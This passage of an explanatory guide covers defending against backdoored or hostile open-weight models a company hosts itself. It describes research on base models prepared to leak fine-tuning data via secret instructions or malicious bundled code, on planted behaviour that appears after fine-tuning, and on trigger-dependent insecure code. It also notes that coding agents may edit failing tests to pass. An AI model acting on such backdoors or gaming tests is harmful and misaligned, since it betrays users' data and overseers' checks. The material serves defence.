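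A small program can replace each known name with a neutral one, such as `client_a`, when it copies files into the agent's sandbox, and restore the real names when a person accepts the change. Staff can then search the model's reasoning for client and country names that the program missed. This search is worthwhile because models often mention what they know about the user. Gupta and colleagues found references to the programmer's background in up to 70% of reasoning texts, although it was irrelevant to the tasks.

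Some work identifies the client even after names are removed. Code that applies the pay grades of US federal employees, for example, is plainly for the US government. The programmer can ask the model for a general function that reads pay grades from a table and fill in the table separately, but this won't always be practical. Removing names also doesn't protect against cues that nobody has thought of. A model could react to a programming library or a date, which the company would have no reason to remove.

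A model's reasoning can reveal problems even when its reply looks normal. In one of Booz Allen's tests, MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against military work in its reasoning, then wrote the code anyway, and the program tried to load six libraries that did not exist. One case is weak evidence that the rule caused the errors, but a company that runs its own model can save the reasoning and review code more closely when the reasoning cites such a rule.

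### Run the program and attack it

A scanner reads code without running it and looks for known signs of danger, such as a password written into the program or an outdated form of encryption. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier research that found a single tool undercounts vulnerabilities. Scanners are fast and cheap, so the payroll company should run at least two on every change.

Scanners are weaker at detecting what is missing from code. Every line may be correct in a function that returns a payslip without checking who asked for it. To catch the flaw, a scanner would need the rule that employees may see only their own payslips, which isn't in the code. Booz Allen reports that flaws in its study often passed standard scanners and code review but were exposed by security testing.

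Security tests run the program and check whether its rules can be broken. The payroll company can write these tests once and run them on every new version.

| Rule | Test |
|---|---|
| Employees can see only their own payslips | Log in as one employee and request another's payslip |
| Only administrators can export salary records | Request the export as an ordinary employee, then without logging in |
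| Nobody can find a password by guessing repeatedly | Send 100 wrong passwords in a minute |
| Text typed by a user never becomes a database command | Enter database commands in every field |
| A password-reset link works only once | Use the same link twice |

A test that tried to open the administrator's page without logging in would have exposed the flaw in the Uyghur community site that R1 built. No one would have needed to know about the trigger or suspect the model, because the test only checks whether the page opens.

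The model that wrote the code should not write its security tests. If its code leaves payslips unprotected, its tests may miss the problem too. A person should decide the security rules, and a different model can help turn them into tests. The tests belong in a folder that the coding agent can't change, because the agent might otherwise edit a failing test to make it pass.

After asking the model to repair code that failed a test, the company should run every test again, including those that passed before. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) found that models often introduced new weaknesses when asked for secure code. For GPT-5, a small version of DeepSeek R1 and two other models, the most common new weakness was a failure to check input properly. The company therefore still needs to test code that the model was asked to make secure.

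### Ask a different developer's model to review the code

Another model can review every change, which people seldom have time to do. It should come from a different developer, because a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. If GLM-5.3 writes the payroll company's code, Mistral's Large 4 or Amazon's Ergo could review it. A fine-tuned version of GLM-5.3 would be a poor choice, even if another company released it under a different name, because it would share most of the original's training.

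The model that reviews the code can be small enough to run on a laptop. The security company SRLabs ran a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on a Mac laptop and had it look for vulnerabilities in a financial app and a voting app. It finished each in under 90 minutes and reported about as many issues as GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, including some that they missed. No source code left the laptop. Security testers and a development team checked the quality of the findings, but SRLabs warns that a similar number of findings does not mean equal ability.

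Different models also tend to find different bugs. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) gives one example. If two reviewers each find 60% of the bugs and their misses are unrelated, together they find 84%, because both miss only 16% (40% of 40%). If they miss the same bugs, the second reviewer adds nothing. Small overlap is therefore encouraging, but it can also mean that many of the reported bugs are not real, so someone still has to check them.

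The reviewer should see the code, the security rules and the surrounding files, but not the author model's description of its work. R1 described its faulty code for the bank in Tibet as following PayPal's best practices, and a reviewer that reads such a claim may judge the code more leniently. The client's name should also be left out, in case the reviewer has biases of its own.

A narrow question usually works better than a request to find any problems. For each function that returns personal data, the company can ask the reviewer to point to the line that checks the user's permission. If the reviewer can't point to one, the change goes to a person. This would catch the missing payslip check, even if the rest of the function looked professional.

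### What people should read themselves

Nobody at the payroll company can give equal care to reading everything the model writes. Suppose its 200 programmers each accept 150 lines of generated code a day, 30,000 in all. At a careful 200 lines an hour, reading it all would take 150 hours a day, the work of about 19 full-time reviewers. If 5% of the code is in sensitive parts of the product, one person can read those 1,500 lines in seven and a half hours.

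The company should list the sensitive folders in its code in advance, so that neither the model nor a hurried programmer decides what needs review. For payroll software, the list would include the code for login, permissions, bank details and encryption, anything that accepts files from outside, and the scripts that build and release the product.

New libraries need a person's approval wherever they appear. If the model names a library that does not exist, as MiniMax M2.5 did, an outsider could later publish a malicious one under that name. The internal server that supplies checked libraries to the sandbox would block it, but a programmer working outside the sandbox might install the malicious library without thinking.

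A human reviewer should be able to explain why each sensitive change is safe, and should reject code that is too complicated to explain. This rule catches both accidental and deliberate flaws. It also helps keep a tired reviewer from approving code because it looks polished. The reviewer should not be the programmer who requested the change, since that person has usually seen it work and wants to move on.

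### How many samples a company needs

CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant thoroughly in the setting where they will use it and not to rely on public benchmarks. The House Homeland Security Committee likewise concludes that Chinese models' security can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may miss. A company can repeat CrowdStrike's experiment to find out whether its own name or industry affects the code, but it needs enough samples to distinguish an effect from chance.

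Suppose the payroll company wants to detect a rise like the one CrowdStrike found, from 19% to 27.2%. A standard formula gives the number of programs it needs for each version of the prompt:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.19 and p₂ is 0.272. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the prompt has no effect. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. The calculation is

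n = 7.85 × (0.154 + 0.198) ÷ 0.0067 ≈ 410

The company therefore needs about 410 programs with the client's name in the prompt and 410 without it. By the same formula, CrowdStrike had only about a 59% chance of detecting a rise of that size in any single comparison with its 250 replies per version. The required number grows quickly as the effect gets smaller.

| Rise in vulnerable code | Programs needed for each version |
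|---|---|
| From 19% to 38% | About 85 |
| From 19% to 27.2% | About 410 |
| From 19% to 23% | About 1,620 |
| From 19% to 21% | About 6,280 |

A comparison on 100 past tasks, run once for each version, would reliably detect a rise only if it reached about 36%. It is a sensible first check for a strong trigger, but it would usually miss an effect the size of CrowdStrike's. A backdoor scanner might miss it too, since Microsoft's test counted only triggers that more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

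Testing more clients requires more samples. If the company compares 20 client descriptions with a neutral prompt and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, it should expect one false alarm even if none of the descriptions matters. Lowering the limit to 0.25% for each comparison keeps the overall chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but detecting the rise to 27.2% then takes about 780 programs per version. The company can use fewer programs overall by testing all 20 descriptions with smaller samples, then repeating only the comparison with the worst result, using 410 new programs per version.

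The formula treats every program as independent, but repeats of one task tend to succeed or fail together, so 410 attempts at a single task would reveal little about the rest of the company's work. Using 82 tasks with five repeats each would be better, with the same tasks for both versions of the prompt. *The Language of Security* (2026) examines how removing one part of a sentence affects the security of code from open models, and the company can borrow the idea as a control. It should include a version of the prompt with a harmless change in wording, such as "for a local restaurant". If that changes the result as much as the client's name does, the name probably isn't the cause.

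If each program takes ten minutes to generate and the server handles 30 at once, a self-hosting company can generate all 820 overnight, in under five hours. Judging them takes more preparation, because the company needs automatic attacks for all 82 tasks. It should run the same attacks on both versions, without recording the client's name anywhere a judge could see it.

A positive result would justify removing the client's name from prompts and perhaps changing models. The other checks would still be needed after a negative result, because about one program in five in CrowdStrike's test was vulnerable even when the prompt named no client.

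## Fine-tune on private data without exposing it

A company that wants a support model to answer the way its own staff do can fine-tune the model on old support tickets. The model can memorise some of the text during training, and the new weights then contain a copy of private data that nobody can easily search or edit. If the company deletes a customer's ticket from its database, the model may still reproduce it for anyone who can query the model or copy its weights.

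### How much a fine-tuned model memorises

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned small models on a million short passages. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model produced the next 50 exactly. After one pass through the data, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had memorised 0.015% of general web passages, 2.6% of code and 4.6% of emails.

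Larger models memorised a larger share of passages. Across Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the share grew in proportion to *N*^0.39 to *N*^0.83, depending on the text, where *N* is model size. A model ten times larger would therefore memorise about 2.5 to 7 times as many passages.

Fine-tuned models are also more likely to reveal secrets that appear repeatedly in their training data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, added email addresses and phone numbers to training data between 1 and 50 times each, then prompted the models with the text that preceded each one. With ordinary fine-tuning, they recovered at least half of the secrets that appeared ten times from two of the four models. A third model reached that level at 50 repetitions, and a phone number in an email signature can easily appear that often in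 a support archive. The fourth, VaultGemma, which its developer had originally trained with formal privacy limits, never reached that level. All four models had only one or two billion parameters, so these counts are not safe limits for larger models.

Many companies fine-tune by training only an adapter, and some publish it. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) studies how someone who has the adapter and its base model can run both to infer whether a particular record was in the training data. Confirming that a named employee appears in a set of disputed-pay tickets would be a leak, even if no text from the tickets was recovered. The payroll company should protect an adapter as carefully as the tickets used to train it.

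### Base models prepared to leak later training data

A dishonest developer could prepare a model before release so that the data users fine-tune it on is easier to recover. The developer can make fine-tuning store examples in a form that is easy to read back, or train the model to repeat fine-tuning examples when it receives a secret instruction. The developer does not need to know who will download the model or what data they will use.

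In *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), Feng and Tramèr gave an early demonstration with small text and image models. They altered the weights so that parts of the network would each capture a piece of training data and then stop changing, which preserved the data until training ended. They recovered whole sentences this way, but only by reading the fine-tuned weights, which a self-hosting company has no reason to hand over. Using queries alone, they reconstructed training data only from a very simple image model.

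A year later, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, recovered text from much larger language models using only queries. They first trained each model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating questions from its training data. After someone fine-tuned the model on different questions, the same instruction made it repeat questions from the new data. The attack recovers only the user's side of each exchange, but in a support archive that side contains customers' descriptions of their problems. The initial training barely changed the models' scores on two general benchmarks.

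Some of this leakage happens without any preparation. Using the same instruction, the researchers recovered 9.1% of the training questions from an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 39.6% from the prepared version.

Zhang and colleagues trace the attack to a common default setting that trains the model to predict the user's question as well as the reply. The payroll company can train only on replies instead. That should weaken the attack considerably, though the model could still memorise private details in the replies.

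*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack carried out by the program code that comes with some models. During fine-tuning, the code finds passwords, keys and similar strings and makes the model memorise them. Disconnecting the training machine from the network does not prevent the theft, because the secrets leave later in the model's replies. An earlier attack that altered only the weights recovered none of these secrets.

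Four code scanners and 30 reviews by AI models all missed the malicious code, which is a strong reason to refuse bundled code on any machine used for fine-tuning. This rule limits the choice of models, because nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models that Li and colleagues surveyed on Hugging Face required such code.

Other attacks target federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their records. Each organisation trains on its own data and sends only its weight changes to a central server. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest server operator could send out a prepared adapter and reconstruct much of the training text from the weight changes sent back. This attack doesn't apply to a company that trains alone, because it sends its weight changes to no one.

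| Work | What the attacker prepares | Access needed later | Models | Data recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Tramèr | Weights | The fine-tuned weights | BERT (text) and ViT (images) | Dozens of training examples |
| Zhang and colleagues | Weights | Queries | Qwen and Llama, 3 to 32 billion parameters | Up to 76.3% of 5,000 questions; 94.9% in ideal conditions |
| Li and colleagues | Bundled code | Queries | Llama, Qwen and Mistral, 3 to 8 billion parameters | Over 98% of planted secrets |
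| Shi and colleagues | Adapter | Weight changes from shared training | BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama, mostly up to 3 billion parameters | 59% to 79% of training examples |

All four are laboratory demonstrations. The ideal conditions in the second row gave the attacker extra knowledge about how the training questions began.

### One support model, two audiences

Suppose the payroll company uses the default setting to fine-tune a model on 5,000 support tickets, and the model's developer has prepared that model as Zhang and colleagues describe.

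If the company puts the model behind a public chat, the developer can use it like any customer, send the secret instruction many times and collect the replies. The firewall does not stop this because the company wants replies to reach customers. At the 76.3% rate, the developer would recover the customer's question from about 3,800 tickets. The researchers sampled 2,000 replies for each version of the instruction, so a limit on messages per customer would slow the theft, but a developer with many accounts could get around it.

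If **only staff** can use the model, its weights still hold the same memorised tickets and planted response, but the attack fails because the developer can't query the fine-tuned model or read its replies.

That protection fails if outsiders can query the model indirectly. If the company uses the model to answer customers' emails automatically, the developer can email the instruction and wait for the reply. An employee who reads every draft would probably notice one that contained another customer's complaint.

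Staff access carries a smaller risk, since an employee might get the model to repeat a ticket they aren't allowed to open. The company should give access only to people who are allowed to see all the training tickets. Before offering the internal model to the public, it should ask whether it would be willing to publish those tickets.

### What the protections cost

| Protection | Effect | Cost | Remaining risk |
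|---|---|---|---|
| Remove secrets from the training data | The model can't memorise what it never sees | Staff time; usually little loss of quality | Secrets that the cleaning misses |
| Retrieve documents when a question arrives | Keeps the documents out of the weights | A search system and longer prompts | Replies can reveal any document the search returns |
| Train with formal privacy limits | Limits the influence of each example | Often a large loss of quality; slower training | Weaker guarantees for repeated secrets |
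| Restrict access | Blocks attackers who need queries or weights | No public use | Staff, intruders and indirect queries |
| Test with canaries | Measures memorisation | Preparation and testing time | Prevents nothing by itself |

**Removing secrets** is the best first step. The payroll company can replace passwords, bank details and names with invented ones, then delete duplicate tickets and repeated signatures. It can also remove the passages the model is most likely to memorise. Borkar and colleagues built a classifier that predicts these before training. Removing the riskiest 10% of code passages reduced the memorised share from 3.72% to 1.87%, while removing a random 10% only reduced it to 3.65%. Removing the riskiest passages had little effect on general performance across the datasets they tested.

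**Retrieval** is usually better than fine-tuning for facts that change or that only some people may see. When a customer asks about overtime, software searches the company's documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. The weights stay the same, so deleting a document keeps it out of future answers. The software has to check permissions before it searches. A public chat window should retrieve only public help pages and the logged-in customer's own records, because a search across all tickets could expose other customers' data even if the model has no backdoor. Retrieved passages in prompt logs need the same protection as the original documents.

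Fine-tuning is still useful for teaching tone or a fixed way of working, and invented tickets may be enough for that.

**Formal privacy limits** use a method called differential privacy. During training, the software caps how much each example can change the weights and adds random noise. For any possible result of training, this guarantees that

P(result with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

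Here δ is a very small number, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 5, one example can make a result at most about 148 times more likely, apart from δ. Noor and colleagues recovered no secrets at this setting, even those repeated 50 times. However, the guarantee covers only one example. For 50 copies of a secret, the exponent rises to 250, which is too large to offer any real protection, so their result for repeated secrets shows only that the attacks they tried failed.

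Quality can drop severely. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mathematics problems, it solved 14% of the test problems without privacy limits, 4.6% at ε = 100 and 1.2% at ε = 4. Training also needed about 1.5 times as much memory and time. Li and colleagues stopped their own attack completely at ε = 4, but on some tasks they lost more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. They also note that malicious bundled code could switch the protection off.

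Feng and Tramèr conclude that ε values above about 8 are unsafe when the user does not trust the base model's developer. They built a backdoor that revealed whether a chosen record was in the training data almost as reliably as the formula permits. Ordinary attacks usually recover much less than the formula allows, so a large ε may look safer than it is.

**Canaries** can also go into the training data, and the company then tries to recover them from the model. Because the company has the weights, it can detect a secret that the model has partly memorised but does not yet repeat. For a four-digit code, it ranks all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gives them, then calculates

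exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank of the real code)

A code that ranks first has an exposure of 13.3, while one in the middle of the list has an exposure of about 1.

The result depends heavily on where the canary appears. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained models to rewrite emails that included a code. When the code was in both the draft and the finished email, the models learned to copy it and could not recall it, even after many repetitions. When the code was only in the finished email, the models had to memorise it. Adding other canaries also changed the results. Support replies often contain account details that are not in the customer's question, so the payroll company should put some of its canaries only in the replies.

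You can't run a canary test with an instruction that only the developer knows. Zhang and colleagues tried to detect their prepared models by using different words to ask for training questions. This recovered 26.7% of the questions when the secret instruction was in plain English, but only 6.2% when it was meaningless text, close to the 4.6% recovered from an ordinary model.

### Test again after fine-tuning

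Fine-tuning can trigger planted behaviour. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, prepared small models to behave normally until somebody fine-tuned them on harmless data. One model inserted a brand name into 0.3% of its replies before fine-tuning and 65.3% after training on mathematics problems. In another test, a 3-billion-parameter model complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before the same kind of training and 94.7% afterwards. Compliance in an ordinary version of that model rose from 4.4% to 24.2%, so fine-tuning weakened its safeguards too, but far less.

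Fine-tuning on general instructions did not bring out the brand name. When one model was fine-tuned on medical questions, the name appeared in 43.6% of replies if all the weights were trained, but in only 8.8% if an adapter was used. The experiments covered models with at most 3 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning can also remove planted behaviour. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) found that training on clean data removed a backdoor from a speech model. A company can't know in advance which effect it will get, so a test of the base model is weak evidence about the fine-tuned one.

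The payroll company should run the same tests before and after fine-tuning, including tasks unrelated to support. If it checks only whether the model answers tickets well, it could miss a change in how the model writes code or handles harmful requests. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the planted behaviour appeared within a few hundred training steps, so a short trial run can expose it before the company pays for a full one.

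The company should repeat the canary test after each later round of training. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning ChatGPT made it reproduce pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. Similarly, a support model that no longer seemed to reproduce its tickets might start to repeat them after a second round of training on something else.

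## Decide which uses to allow

None of the tests so far can prove that a downloaded model is harmless, so a company also has to decide which jobs to trust it with. The same model can be acceptable for one job but not another, because the damage a hostile model could do depends on how it is used.

| Use | Harm if the model is hostile | Controls needed | Refuse when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising internal text | It leaves out or distorts facts that people rely on | Isolated server; chat page that loads no outside images; originals within easy reach | Readers will act on the summary without being able to check it |
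| Drafting code | It adds security holes to the company's product | Security tests; a second developer's model as reviewer; human review of sensitive parts | Nobody has time to test and review the code |
| Acting as an agent | It steals credentials, or alters or deletes files | Sandbox; no real credentials; approval before anything goes outside | The job needs private data and open internet access together, or unsupervised changes to live systems |
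| Working in defence or critical infrastructure | It exposes military secrets or helps to cause an outage | Legal clearance; disconnected machines; independent checks of every result | A law or contract excludes the developer, or a mistake would do harm before anyone could catch it |

Summaries carry the least risk because staff can check them against the original. A hostile model could leave the termination clause out of a contract summary, and someone who read only the summary would not notice. The payroll company can let staff use summaries to find the right document, but require them to read the original before they sign or pay anything.

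The last row depends on the task more than on the industry. A power company that uses a model to draft its staff newsletter takes no more risk than any other firm would. If the same model recommends switch settings to the control room, an operator may have only seconds to spot a bad recommendation.

### A break-even estimate

A rough calculation shows how much suspicion each use can tolerate. Let *B* be what the model saves in a year compared with the best model from a developer the company trusts more. Let *L* be the loss if the model deliberately harmed the company, and *c* the share of that loss the controls would prevent. The model is worth using if the yearly chance of deliberate harm is below

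p = B ÷ [L × (1 − c)]

Suppose GLM-5.3 saves the payroll company $500,000 a year, a planted flaw could cost the company $20 million, and the company's controls would prevent three-quarters of that loss, leaving $5 million. The break-even chance is then 500,000 ÷ 5,000,000, or 10%. For a defence contractor with the same savings and controls but a potential loss of $5 billion, it is 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. Even if better controls prevented 95% of the loss, the contractor's break-even chance would rise only to 1 in 500.

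These amounts are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of harm. In the earlier example, where a scanner finds 20% of backdoors, a model with a clean scan still had a 1 in 125 chance of containing one. The payroll company can assume that most such backdoors would be meant for somebody else, but a defence contractor can't because it is an obvious target. The contractor's limit is so low that no available test could show that the model is safe enough.

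The formula also treats every loss as a sum of money. A company should refuse any use whose worst outcome it could not repair, even if that outcome looks very unlikely.

### What the law already restricts

Most American rules on Chinese models apply to governments and their contractors. The table lists the main federal rules, one state's order and two pending bills. All six would cover DeepSeek's app and hosted service, so the last column shows whether each would also cover downloaded weights.

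| Rule | Status | Who must comply | Developers covered | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security Order 2026-01 | Issued July 2026 | Federal civilian agencies | DeepSeek and affiliates | Almost certainly, including inside other companies' products |
| Defence act, section 1532 | Law since December 2025 | The Pentagon and its contractors | DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, and other companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Yes |
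| Defence act, section 6604 | Law since December 2025 | Intelligence agencies | DeepSeek | Probably |
| Virginia Executive Order 46 | Issued February 2025 | State staff, and others using state equipment or wireless networks | DeepSeek | Probably, on state equipment |
| Senate bill S. 765 | Pending | Federal executive agencies | DeepSeek | Probably not |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Pending | Federal agencies | Developers controlled by foreign adversaries | Yes |

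The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they have, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). DHS dated the order 24 July 2026 and published it on 20 October. National security systems are exempt, and an agency can ask for an exception if, for example, removal would disrupt a critical mission.

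Self-hosting avoids most of the risks DHS lists, because they come from DeepSeek's app and its servers in China. DHS also warns that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but according to Bot Mutiny, the only research it cites is on flaws in the iPhone app. An agency still can't keep a DeepSeek model just by moving it to an isolated server. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the order does not affect private computers or personal use, and that DeepSeek is hard to track inside other companies' products.

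The defence act covers many more developers. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that section 1532 bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using AI that comes from the four listed countries or is under their influence. The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban case by case for research, evaluation and some national security work. The law firm Freshfields warns that contractors need to investigate a model's origin and ownership to know whether the ban covers it. Section 6604 requires intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from all their systems, according to Legis1.

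Suppose the payroll company wins a contract to pay staff at a military base. It could not use GLM-5.3 for that work without a waiver, because Z.ai is a Chinese company. If the customer were a civilian agency, the contract might rule out GLM-5.3, but the DHS order would not, because it covers only DeepSeek. Self-hosting makes no difference in either case.

The list of excluded developers can grow without a new law. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) describes how a federal council reviews a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. After an order against the software company Acronis, the National Law Review noted that contractors still had to guess what counted as prohibited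 "use". A contractor that plans to write code with an excluded model and sell only the finished program should first get a written answer from the agency on whether that counts.

State rules also began with DeepSeek. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Virginia's order bans downloading or using DeepSeek's AI on state devices, and that Texas and New York took similar steps. Italy's data-protection authority blocked the DeepSeek chatbot in January 2025 over its handling of personal data, but the block did not affect people running the weights themselves. Australia ordered DeepSeek products off federal government systems the following month.

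### What Congress has pending

The No Adversarial AI Act would go furthest. MeriTalk reported that it would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from companies with ties to foreign adversaries. SecurityWeek reported that the council that reviews suppliers would identify the systems to ban. Research and counterterrorism could qualify for exceptions. The bill had not passed by 19 October 2026, when its sponsor, John Moolenaar, said it would build on the DHS order, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

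S. 765 is much narrower. It covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High Flyer, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. That arguably excludes a copy of the weights on an agency's own server. For civilian agencies, the DHS order already covers more than this bill would.

Congress has also considered a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, which The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

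### Exclusion or security standards

According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the November 2026 House report recommends barring Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process. Its 12 recommendations also include a standard for recording where models come from, systematic testing of Chinese models and a programme to build American open-weight ones. Booz Allen also wants to restrict Chinese models in sensitive work, but its study of code security has serious gaps.

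A government department has reason to exclude Chinese models even without that study. Nobody can reliably find a well-hidden backdoor in a large model, and a department is an obvious target for one. It can also manage with a somewhat weaker model from a developer it trusts more. If only a Chinese model can do an important job, the department can apply for a waiver.

Some of the committees' evidence is about a different danger, criminals using open models. The House Homeland Security Committee describes break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Bot Mutiny also cites the committees' finding that someone could cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. Both are reasons to worry about publishing the weights of powerful models, but barring a federal agency from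 running those models would not stop criminals from using them.

Fedasiuk argues against a general ban because anyone can download DeepSeek and Qwen from dozens of sites, and a ban could also cover thousands of adapted models whose makers have no connection with Chinese intelligence. He would instead require AI services to disclose where they process and store data, much as food companies label ingredients. Federal contractors would face a stricter rule against using models that process data on servers located in adversary countries or accessible to them. American cloud companies could distribute only models that met minimum scores on safety tests.

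That contractor rule shows where he and the committees disagree. GLM-5.3 on a contractor's isolated server sends no data to China, so it would meet Fedasiuk's rule, but the committees would exclude it. His rule addresses espionage, while theirs also guards against sabotage through the weights. Fedasiuk accepts that no certificate can guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

Fedasiuk's minimum scores would not close that gap. He suggests testing how easily users can get a model to help with harmful requests. In government tests he cites, DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94% of such requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for leading American models. That is a good measure of how useful a model is to criminals, but it shows little about whether the model would act against its own user. He also expects the minimum scores to exclude many Chinese models from American clouds, so the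 standard would work partly as a ban.

Writing in Lawfare, Uren stresses that a ban would deprive companies of Chinese open models that are cheap, run on their own hardware and can do serious security work. Hugging Face used one to investigate a break-in after closed models blocked the work, and a ban would have taken that option away. Uren also cites an Axios source who said that the big AI companies or their supporters press the administration for a ban on such models a few times a year. Those companies sell the closed alternatives, so a government should want independent evidence before accepting their advice.

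The two sides disagree less than the word "ban" suggests. Fedasiuk calls some of the proposed limits on government use a sensible first response, and Uren opposes an outright ban. The evidence supports keeping models from untrusted developers out of the most sensitive government and infrastructure work, where one successful act of sabotage could outweigh years of savings, but it does not support forbidding Airbnb to summarise support calls with Qwen.

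### How far the Huawei comparison holds

The House committees compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but some phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it.

Self-hosted models differ most from Huawei equipment in remote control. Mobile network equipment stays connected, carries other people's calls and data, and receives software updates from its maker. A hostile maker could use an update to add spying functions years after the sale. The developer of a self-hosted model can't change the copy on a customer's server, and the weights can't open a connection. DeepSeek's hosted service is much more like Huawei equipment, because DeepSeek receives the data and can change the model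 at any time.

Replacing a model is also usually easier than replacing Huawei equipment, as DoorDash's estimates suggest, and it requires no work on cell towers. But the committees are right that models are harder to find. An inspector can identify a Huawei radio by its label, while a model can be renamed and built into another company's product without any label.

A model's work also remains after you remove the model. If the payroll company replaced GLM-5.3, all the code GLM-5.3 had written would still be in the product, along with any planted flaws. The company might spend far longer checking that code than installing the new model.

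The comparison with Huawei is strongest on dependence. Customers bought Huawei equipment for its price and then found it expensive to replace, and the committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Fedasiuk instead concludes from Huawei's case that restrictions do not make American alternatives more attractive to buyers who care most about price, so the United States would also need to offer a cheap product of its own.

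### What changes after approval

The company should approve one version of a model for one use, because later changes can make the earlier tests irrelevant.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New version of the weights | Everything, from file hashes to code tests |
| New chat template or inference server | The template, outbound traffic and a sample of past tasks |
| Fine-tuning | Planted behaviour, memorised secrets and unrelated tasks |
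| New tool or new data for an agent | Sandbox limits and resistance to hidden instructions |
| New customer or country | The law, the contract and the effect of the customer's name on code |

A new release can also come with stricter licence terms, as some from Chinese developers have. The company should save each version's licence and have a lawyer compare it with the next version's before anyone installs the update. Chinese developers may also stop releasing new versions abroad if Beijing restricts exports.

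American sanctions could also affect the relationship. Uren quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in July 2026 that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese AI companies. Z.ai is already on the Entity List, which limits what Americans may export to it but doesn't by itself forbid anyone to run a downloaded model. Financial sanctions could prevent an American company from paying the developer for a licence or support.

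If the company stays on an old version, the model will keep working, but its knowledge will go out of date. It may recommend a library in which researchers have since found a security hole. It also won't be trained to resist new ways of hijacking agents. The inference server still needs security updates, and an update may eventually drop support for the old model. The company would then have to either keep running an unsafe server or switch models without having planned to.

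A tested replacement makes that choice easier. The payroll company could keep Mistral's Large 4 in its approved storage and run the same 50 past tasks on it whenever either model changes. One day a year, the company could use the replacement for all its real work. Staff would then find out which prompts, tools and fine-tuned adapters work only with GLM-5.3 while they still had time to fix them.

### Record where the model is used

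To replace a model or follow a new legal order about it, the company has to know which of its products contain that model. It can find out from an AI bill of materials, a list of the parts in an AI system. The House Rules Committee published a proposed 2026 amendment that would require such a list for the Pentagon within 48 hours of a request. The list would have to be machine-readable, cover software, data and hardware, and contain enough detail for officials to judge the effect of a newly discovered flaw.

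An analyst named Gogia, quoted by longform.social, would include the base model, the history of changes to it, the datasets and the country where it runs. He adds that the list needs continuous updates, because a model can change without a new purchase that would prompt a review. The payroll company's entry for its coding assistant might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and owner | Internal coding assistant; head of engineering |
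| Base model and developer | GLM-5.3, Z.ai, China |
| Version | Commit hash and file hashes from the provenance record |
| Changes | Compressed in-house to one byte per weight; no fine-tuning |
| Location | Isolated server in the company's own data centre |
| Access | Stand-in code repository and test database |
| Output kept elsewhere | Code in the payroll product, marked with the model's version |
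| Approved use | Drafting code for private customers; no defence contracts |
| Licence | Saved copy, with the date of legal review |
| Replacement | Large 4, with the date of the last test |

Programmers' existing tools need to help fill in the output field. When a programmer accepts generated code, the coding assistant can add the model's name and version to the change record in the repository. If researchers later find a backdoor in GLM-5.3, the company can search for every change the model wrote and review first those that affect logins and bank details.

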